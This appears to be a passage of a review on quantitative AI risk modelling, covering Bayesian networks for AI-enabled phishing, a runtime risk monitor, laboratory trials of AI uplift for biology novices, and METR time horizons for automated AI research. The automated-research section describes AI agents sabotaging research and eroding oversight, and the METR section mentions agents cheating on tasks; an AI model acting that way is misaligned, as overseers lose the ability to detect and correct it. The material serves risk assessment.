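SaferAI's cyber models can be updated only with scores on two benchmarks, although a jump in phishing complaints or a drop in the price of black-market hacking services would also be evidence about the risk. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want to combine all such evidence in Bayesian networks and use the result to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. Their report, written at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, uses phishing as its case study. Several of them also worked on the workshop paper about open problems in risk modelling.

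### The variables and their evidence

The Berkeley team starts from three ways AI helps phishers, taken from Schmitt and Flechais, and adds the volume of attacks as a fourth. It treats each as a candidate node and lists the kinds of evidence that could inform it.

| Node | Tests of AI models | Evidence from outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Standard benchmarks; attempts to get past refusals and content filters | None listed |
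| Targeting and personalisation | Standard benchmarks | Threat intelligence on attackers' current methods |
| Automated attack infrastructure | Tests of multi-step planning, tool use and autonomous work | Price and availability of malicious AI services |
| Volume and scope of phishing | None listed | Past attack counts; attackers' access to powerful models; studies of uplift at different skill levels |

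Some of this evidence already exists. In a 2024 experiment, an automated system that researched its targets online got 54% of them to click on its links, about the same as human experts and compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. On infrastructure, researchers using GPT-3.5 took 29 seconds on average to build a basic phishing page, but only 31% of attempts worked.

The evidence on volume is harder to interpret. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020. ChatGPT was released more than two years into that period, so the rise alone doesn't show how much of it is due to AI. The team also warns that industry reports may overstate phishing to drive demand, and some of the team's own phishing statistics come from Proofpoint, which sells email security.

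The team gives the example of an arrow from a model's autonomy to the scale of attacks. Defences can also be nodes, so the network can represent how better phishing and better filters compete.

### Where the probabilities come from

The Berkeley team would set the network's starting and conditional probabilities from expert estimates, weight each estimate by the expert's confidence, and then update them with field data. The weight works like the size of an imaginary sample. If an expert puts a probability at 60% with a weight of 10, that counts as 6 successes in 10 cases. If researchers then observe 12 successes in 40 real cases, the combined estimate is 18 in 50, or 36%. With a weight of 100, it would be 72 in 140, or 51%.

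Real data usually have gaps, so the team suggests expectation maximisation, an algorithm that fills the gaps using the current probabilities, re-estimates the probabilities from the completed data, and repeats.

The proposal has steps, indicators and a general update rule, but it doesn't specify how to convert a benchmark score into a probability. The team treats evaluations as partial evidence, since they test narrow skills and usually establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. The team leaves the exact procedure for combining scores, threat reports and expert opinion to future research.

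### One observation, followed through the network

The text of the Berkeley report contains no conditional probabilities for phishing, so the following network uses illustrative arrows and numbers. It leaves out realistic content, on the assumption that current models already write convincing messages. The other variables are yes-or-no questions:

- Autonomy: can available AI models carry out long tasks on their own? The starting probability is 50%.
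- Targeting: can phishers use AI to personalise messages on a large scale? 90% if the models are autonomous, 30% if not.
- Infrastructure: can phishers use AI to automate building and sending their attacks? 80% if the models are autonomous, 20% if not.
- Volume: does the number of attacks rise sharply? 70% if phishers can automate their infrastructure, 30% if not.
- Losses: do annual losses exceed a limit set by a regulator? 40% if both targeting and volume are "yes", 10% if only one is, and 2% if neither is.

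Before any new evidence, the chance that losses exceed the limit is 18.2%. Then police arrest a gang that has automated its whole operation with AI, which settles the infrastructure question. The change spreads as follows:

1. Volume depends directly on infrastructure, so its probability rises from 50% to 70%.
2. By Bayes' rule, autonomy rises from 50% to 80%, because automated infrastructure is four times as likely with autonomous models as without them.
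3. Targeting depends on autonomy, so it rises from 60% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.
4. The chance of excessive losses becomes 0.78 × 0.7 × 0.4 + (0.78 × 0.3 + 0.22 × 0.7) × 0.1 + 0.22 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 25.9%.

The third change would not occur in a chain of independent steps. No arrow connects infrastructure to targeting, but both depend on autonomy, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other. If targeting had stayed at 60%, the final figure would have been only 21.6%.

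The network can also infer causes from effects, which the Berkeley team calls diagnostic reasoning. If the first news had been a sharp rise in attacks, with no arrest, the probability of autonomous models would have risen from 50% to 62%, and the probability of excessive losses would have risen to 30.2%.

A laboratory test has a weaker effect than an arrest because it leaves some doubt about whether phishers could use the AI model to automate their infrastructure. Suppose that the model passes a planning test 90% of the time if they could, and 30% of the time if they could not. A pass raises the probability that they could to 75% and the chance of excessive losses to 22.0%.

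### From the network to a threshold

The Berkeley team turned to Bayesian networks after reviewing the cyber thresholds of leading AI developers. Most were vaguely worded yes-or-no cut-offs. Many also compared each new model with earlier ones, which lets risk build up unnoticed. If five models in a row each add 10% to the risk from the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the total rises by 61%. A few thresholds were numerical. The AI company Magic, for example, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but a later version dropped it.

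The team instead proposes breaking a threshold written in words into variables that together cover everything in it, then connecting them in a network. The last node represents the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and the network gives a probability for each state. Analysts can then vary the other nodes to see which matter most, and set intermediate limits on those.

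In the illustrative network, the chance of excessive losses is 10.5% if phishers cannot automate their infrastructure and 25.9% if they can. Suppose the regulator will accept at most a 20% chance. The probability that phishers can automate their infrastructure must then be no higher than (20 − 10.5) ÷ (25.9 − 10.5), or about 62%. That probability was 50% before the planning test, and a pass would raise it to 75%, which is over the limit. This method derives the capability limit from a limit on harm, whereas most developers set the capability limit first.

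The Berkeley team says that choosing a threshold, such as the 20%, is a question for society that statistics cannot answer, and it does not propose a single definitive one. It adds that people mostly do not choose to take on AI cyber risks, which companies and governments control, and that public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards.

The team acknowledges other limits. Yes-or-no nodes leave out partial successes. Data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, and experts disagree about how severe the theoretical threats are. Analysts have to keep reviewing a network's structure as well as its numbers.

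Validation is harder still, since no dataset of intolerable AI events exists. For future research, the team suggests partial tests adapted from work on expert-built networks. One is to check whether specialists agree that the network measures what it is meant to. Another is to check whether the network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents, such as a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month.

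Sensitivity analysis can at least show where an error would matter. In the illustrative network, doubling the 2% figure for losses raises the starting chance only from 18.2% to 18.7%. Doubling the 40% figure raises it to 31.6%, so experts should spend their time on estimating the 40% figure.

### Networks and scenarios compared

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare the Berkeley proposal with the scenario-based method behind SaferAI's nine cyber models. Both use Bayesian networks, but a SaferAI scenario follows one type of attacker through one attack in detail, while the Berkeley network represents the wider set of conditions that determine whether a threat crosses a threshold.

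The scenario method assumes that a few representative attacks can represent the whole risk, and SaferAI's version also treats all parameters as independent. The Berkeley method assumes that analysts can identify the variables that matter and that influence runs in one direction. The assumption of one-way influence fits phishing poorly, because better filters change what phishers do, which in turn changes the filters.

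Both methods need experts to supply numbers. A scenario needs a baseline from past attacks, then an estimate of AI's effect on each step at each level of ability. For a network, experts must fill in full probability tables, which take 11 numbers even in the small phishing network above.

Analysts update a scenario model through its chosen indicator, and a higher benchmark score selects a different expert estimate. They can add other evidence, but they first have to ask experts what it implies. In an online discussion of their post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's researchers said they were working on adding cyber ranges, incident trackers and transcript analysis. They also said some experts had found the benchmark task irrelevant to the attack step they had to estimate. A Bayesian network can take in evidence at any node, provided someone has worked out what it implies there.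 The Berkeley design suits mixed evidence better, but SaferAI's models already have numbers that others can check and criticise.

Workshop participants expected the field to need several models, partly because answering different questions requires different ones. Setting a threshold requires a conservative model that is clear near the boundary, while choosing between defences requires one that accurately represents how each defence interrupts an attack. Scenario models cover only some possible attacks, so their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. This makes them a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe, and a network limited to phishing has the same weakness.

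Several models can also be useful when their totals disagree. If one puts annual damage at $100 million and another at $1 billion, but in both, better email filters prevent more damage than staff training, a company can act on the ranking. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging gives more weight to models that predict better. AI risk models have almost no record of predictions to base such weights on, so for now agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be in forecasting. Models that rely on the same experts or benchmarks could also share mistakes.

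### Tracking the assumptions

Risk models go out of date when their assumptions do. Workshop participants considered keeping a model up to date easier than fully validating it. They suggested recording, for each parameter, the assumptions behind it, the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are. Maintainers can then check which assumptions new information undermines. Useful sources of new information include threat intelligence, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models.

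The 31% success rate for building phishing pages shows what such a record could contain. The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 that could handle about 16,000 tokens (short chunks of text) at a time, and the Berkeley team attributes the failures partly to that limit. GPT-5 can handle 400,000. If the record had listed the limit as an assumption, the release of a model with a much higher limit would have signaled that the 31% needed review. A risk model that kept the old figure would probably underestimate how easily phishers can automate their work.

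The example also shows why workshop participants wanted changes in the evidence to trigger updates to a risk model. A fixed schedule can leave the model out of date when AI is advancing quickly, and waste effort re-checking it when little has changed. Triggers only work if somebody watches for them. AI developers hold the usage logs, and the workshop paper leaves open who should have access to them and who should have the authority and money to act. Participants also worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation had too few resources to keep up.

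### Updating from a system's behaviour

A more ambitious approach is to update the risk estimate continually while an AI system is in use. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that does this using only what the system receives and what it does in response. From these it estimates three hidden quantities: the risks arising from the system's datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms.

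The monitor repeats a cycle of four stages:

- Surprise: it compares the latest interaction with what it had predicted. The less likely it had considered the interaction, the higher the surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability. An interaction given a 50% chance scores about 0.7, and one given a 1% chance scores about 4.6.
- Explain: it estimates which hidden risks could account for the behaviour, while allowing for the normal ups and downs of a conversation or task.
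- Learn: it adjusts its own parameters, including the rules it uses to decide when to intervene.
- Predict: it forecasts the next interactions.

Each of the three risks has a budget, the most the operator will accept from that source. When an estimate approaches or exceeds its budget, the monitor can restrict the system's data, computing power or choice of model. The aim is to keep all three risks within budget over a set period with a high, pre-specified probability.

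The monitor can learn which behaviour points to which risk by training on a database of past cases with evidence about their causes, for example from audits or controlled experiments. New cases enter the database provisionally and become training examples only after further evidence supports the monitor's explanation, which keeps it from training on its own unconfirmed guesses.

Banerjee and Raju describe the three-way split as an approximation and acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each source contributes. The split also fits poorly with a risk model of phishing. "Dataset risk" is not a step towards a stolen password, and the monitor reports normalised ratings rather than amounts of harm. It would also have data only on the conversation in which someone asked for a phishing email, not on the victims. A system that routinely helped phishers might cause little surprise,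 so the monitor would have to identify the harm from its database.

Banerjee and Raju offer an illustrative example and mathematical guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions, such as well-calibrated probabilities. They do not list a test on real data among their contributions. A first test could run the monitor on logs from a system whose faults investigators had already traced, and check whether it identified the right component.

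## Biological misuse: benchmark scores and laboratory trials

The cyber risk models rely on experts to turn benchmark scores into probabilities, with no experiment to check their estimates. Researchers have run such an experiment for one step of a biological risk model, in which someone with no scientific training uses an AI model to recreate a dangerous virus and starts an epidemic. The step is the laboratory work, which the novice has to do by hand. The usual indicator for this step is a benchmark that scores the AI model on questions about such work.

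*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that determining whether AI raises biological risk requires a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account. It found the existing studies speculative or weak in method. Researchers have since produced better evidence, much of it on the gap between answering questions about an experiment and carrying one out.

### What the benchmarks measure

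The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting failed virology experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent AI model, virology experts developed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The report also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar test focused on pathogens that biosecurity experts picked for their potential use in weapons. The report describes both as tests of knowledge and says the virology test does not measure whether a model could support biological misuse from beginning to end.

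AI models now do much better than individual specialists on the virology test. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), in the Hindustan Times, about three dozen experts who answered parts of the test averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. Scores are not always comparable, because the Beam evaluation leaves out 172 questions that require images, which by its count is more than half the test.

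These scores have made the benchmarks less useful to developers. In a post published by METR (2026), an organiser of the laboratory trial described below explains that companies used to cite below-expert scores as a reason to rule out serious risk, but could no longer do so once models outscored the experts.

Newer benchmarks resemble laboratory work more closely. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records that the laboratory had at the time, chooses the next experiment, and earns marks for matching the laboratory's decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This small company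 test, with one run per task, suggests that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to use it at the right moment.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks on raw experimental data. It notes that everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images, whereas older benchmarks often use charts and pictures selected for scientific papers.

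Knowledge does not always translate into laboratory skill, even when AI agents do the work themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a 2025 study in which agents designed experiments, ran an atomic-force microscope and analysed the results. The agents' scores on questions about the field did not reliably predict how well they performed these tasks.

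Novices also lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2026) cited tacit knowledge, along with uncertain and variable biological data, as a reason uplift in biology is hard to quantify.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, the non-profit Active Site brought 153 people into a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the study's techniques. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants.

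All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The 76 people in the other group could use only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices.

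The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions beyond safety training, and the participants had to work out which of the available materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

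| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated from all the tasks together | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

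The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. It did better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the AI group's higher success rate on that task was statistically significant.

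The AI group also got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the practice exercise into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on all of them except the final step of assembling DNA. Many novices with AI made some progress on a task, then failed at the same late stages as everyone else.

### Why the trial does not settle the question

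Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the comparison group. The interval for the ratio of the groups' success runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore cannot rule out that AI doubled the odds.

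Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. It estimates the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 times, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

The interval includes both 1 and 2, so the result is consistent with no uplift and with a doubling, but a fivefold effect on a typical task is very unlikely for these novices and models. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so another trial is needed to confirm the estimate of 1.42.

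The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and more restrictive in others. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, learn to use AI models better, or add specialised tools, so Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case. The trial also covered only novices. METR's post points out that a trial of whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

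### Bad advice or unskilled hands

If a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back, better AI models would make little difference until they could teach it. But if wrong advice held them back, newer models might already give better advice.

Some of the trial's evidence supports the tacit-knowledge explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show a technique instead of describing it. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models helped, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

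However, the models often gave wrong advice about assembling DNA. Joe Torres, a senior author on the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined how often such errors mattered. They and others at SecureBio and RAND compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks.

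Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 members of the AI group had used both the right materials for assembling DNA and a method that could work. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 members as choosing the right materials, which gave a success rate of 21% and made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Many of those 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones.

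If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. But it shows that a model's knowledge can matter a great deal to one part of the step and very little to another.

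Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly worded questions better. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but these checks tested only the models, not novices using them. Nobody knows how many novices would follow the better advice, or what they would then get wrong. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

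### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports a separate trial in which novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with no laboratory work. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

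Accuracy was still low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, reports 5% without AI and 17% with it. The lower end of the interval for the computer trial, 2.63, is almost exactly the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task. The gap between the two trials is also less surprising given that a novice in a laboratory has to act on the model's answer, whereas a novice at a computer can just pass it on.

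The novices also used the models badly, and models alone often did better than novices with models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half what the latest models score alone, though the novices may have had older models. Two gaps therefore separate a benchmark score from laboratory success. Novices get only part of the information a model can provide, and they can put only part of that into practice in the laboratory. Better models could narrow the first gap quickly, especially if they need less careful prompting. Only laboratory trials would show whether the second gap was narrowing.

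Repeating the laboratory trial is feasible but slow. Four leading AI models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. METR's post proposes running trials about every six months, testing several models at once, and using the results to recalibrate the benchmarks that companies can run on every model between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for well-known biology benchmarks, and the main obstacle was finding people able to run it. This schedule would suit models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release, but for models with public weights, a trial that found a large effect would come too late.

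### From a test score to the risk of an epidemic

Forecasters can link a benchmark result directly to the final harm, without estimating each step in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, whom the institute invited for their strong records. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026.

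*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a second survey that the institute later ran around the laboratory trial. The survey asked 77 people about a slightly broader event, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The table gives median estimates from the experts in the first survey and from all respondents in the second.

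| Survey | Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | None | 0.3% |
| 2025 study | AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| 2025 study | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 2025 study | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Trial survey | None | 0.3% |
| Trial survey | In a repeat of the trial, 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
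| Trial survey | In a repeat of the trial, 50% succeed | 1.3% |

The safeguards in the fourth row are measures that prevent users from bypassing a model's refusals, a requirement that developers keep the weights of leading models private, and a requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that together these would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. That estimate depends on every leading model remaining protected by its safeguards.

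The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had met the virology condition by April 2025, which the experts had not expected until after 2030. Anyone who applied the link literally would have raised their risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% that spring.

People do not seem to have applied this conditional forecast. The trial survey took place after August 2025, months after o3 had met the condition, yet its respondents still put the risk at 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents, and AI companies had strengthened their safeguards that year, which may partly explain why the estimate was no higher. But a fivefold rise in risk should have raised it somewhat, particularly as the second survey defined the event more broadly.

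A likely reason is that people who expect a result after 2030, when asked to imagine it by early 2026, also imagine AI advancing rapidly in many other abilities. Some of the rise to 1.5% would then come from this imagined progress. The actual early result might instead have meant that the test was easier for AI than expected.

The experts' own estimates suggest that they read too much into the test. In the second survey, their risk estimate came close to the one they had given for a top score on a set of virology questions only when AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Even then, it was slightly lower. Most people would consider AI with that effect much more dangerous than a top score, because the hardest technical step would have largely disappeared. In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of participants with access to o3, the model that had met the virology condition, completed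 the core tasks.

### What the direct link leaves out

As with cyber damage, asking forecasters for the total lets them account for reactions that a formula leaves out, and requires no estimates for steps without data. The 2025 study also states its condition precisely enough for anyone to check whether a model has met it.

But it does not record why the experts thought a high score would be dangerous. If they had assumed that a high score meant novices could do the laboratory work, the trial was evidence against that assumption, and nobody could adjust the 1.5% without asking them again. It also does not cover models that score higher than the top team, just as SaferAI's mapping stops at the hardest hacking puzzle its experts considered.

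The second survey partly fixed this by using the laboratory trial as the indicator. Before seeing the results, respondents expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists gave the highest forecasts, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the lowest, at 8% and 16%. In the trial, 6.6% of novices completed the tasks with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

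This change is small given how wrong the forecasts had been, which suggests that the respondents thought laboratory skill explained only part of the risk. The hypothetical results in the table also suggest this, since a fivefold advantage for the AI group roughly doubles the estimated risk. Individual estimates also vary widely. Before the results, the middle half of the respondents gave figures from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, although the range narrowed considerably in the second round.

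The respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. There is some reason to doubt these forecasts, because experts in the earlier study expected the virology result years later than it happened. However, forecasters made the opposite error on this particular question, overestimating how much mid-2025 models would help in the laboratory.

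*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk of epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups into six inputs: the number of people at each level of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try, the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti drew the values from historical cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. He later became a senior author of the laboratory trial.

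Righetti's threshold would be met if a randomised trial found that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If that happened and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

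In this calculation, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because the model assumes that trained biologists are more likely to try than the people who newly gain the skill. A direct forecast would not show this assumption, but here anyone who disagrees with it can change it and recalculate.

The laboratory trial can be compared only roughly with Righetti's threshold, because the participants were mostly undergraduates and the tasks were simpler than making influenza. The trial's best estimate is no rise. But if 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the top of the trial's interval is 2.62 times that rate, or about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 points. The trial therefore does not quite rule out a 10-point rise with mid-2025 models. To use a new trial in his model, an analyst would change the share of people who can do the laboratory work,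 and would revise the other five inputs only if the trial gave a reason to.

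## Automated AI research: time horizons and developers' own speed measures

When AI models help build their successors, much of the danger comes from the speed of the process, and the developers hold most of the evidence about it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, describes a pathway in which competition pushes a company to hand more of its research to AI agents. The company's staff then understand less about how it trains and tests its models, so they are less likely to notice a mistake, or sabotage by an agent with aims of its own. If the agents also speed up the research, dangerous abilities may arrive before developers have safeguards ready or governments can respond, which the paper calls adaptation lag. A stolen model would also be more dangerous, because it could keep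 improving after the theft.

Clymer and colleagues describe two thresholds on this pathway. The lower one is reached when agents automate most research, meaning that a company would lose more by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The higher one is rapid improvement to catastrophic abilities, for example within a year, with little human help and limited computing power. They call the mechanisms behind the higher threshold speculative and accept that AI may never cross it.

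| Step | Indicator | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do long research tasks | METR's time horizon | Few tasks that need judgement |
| AI does a large share of the research | Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads | No independent rating |
| Progress speeds up because of AI | Growth in benchmark scores | Separating AI's effect from other causes |
| The speed-up feeds itself | No agreed measure | Data on bottlenecks, which companies keep private |
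| Oversight and safeguards fall behind | No agreed measure | Almost everything |

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the speed-up of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in ability. They want AI companies to track it themselves, since outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signs. Language models drafted the report under the researchers' direction.

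### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known indicator for the first step comes from METR, whose researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure:

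1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success for each task length.
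4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

The curve can be written with the 50% horizon h, the task length t, and a number b for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Suppose h is 2 hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, because 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and a 20% chance on an 8-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be 73 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

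A model with a given 50% horizon can reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually take several times less time than a person would need. The people METR pays to do the tasks do not know the project, so METR compares the tasks with what a new hire could do in the same time.

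In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the sample of people METR compares models with is small and biased, and that tasks a computer can score leave out the value judgements of real work. METR accepts part of this, having found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. The objection about the sample matters less for the trend, because a consistent error in the human times would shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

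Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart does not show that ability grew at a steady rate.

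### From a trend to a forecast

METR's first paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post for AI forecasters, put the figure for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Forecasters extend the trend to a task length they think matters. Clymer and colleagues, for example, projected that agents might do a full week's software work by early 2027. Sarma and colleagues would revise any forecast of slow progress once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

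METR has also used the horizon directly to judge risk. In November 2025, it estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk step up from GPT-5, partly because the estimate was in line with the trend. This resembles an explicit link, with a step in a risk model (automated research), an indicator (the horizon) and a rough mapping between them, although the mapping gives no probability.

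Uncertainty about a single model's time horizon can outweigh uncertainty about the trend. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A 40-hour horizon is 1.7 doublings above that, which takes six months at the faster rate and a year at the slower one. But as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the model could be three doublings short of 40 hours or already past it.

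### When the tests run out

An indicator saturates when almost every new model gets nearly the highest score. In the fraud chain, the test moved the probability that the model could sustain a deception from 20% to 43%. Suppose now that capable models pass 99% of the time and others 95%:

- chance of a pass: 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.198 + 0.76 = 0.958
- chance that the model is capable, given the pass: 0.198 ÷ 0.958 = 0.207

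A pass raises the estimated probability from 20% to 20.7% and the expected number of successful frauds from 5.0 to 5.1. A fail would cut the probability to about 5%, but only one evaluation in 24 would end in a fail. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

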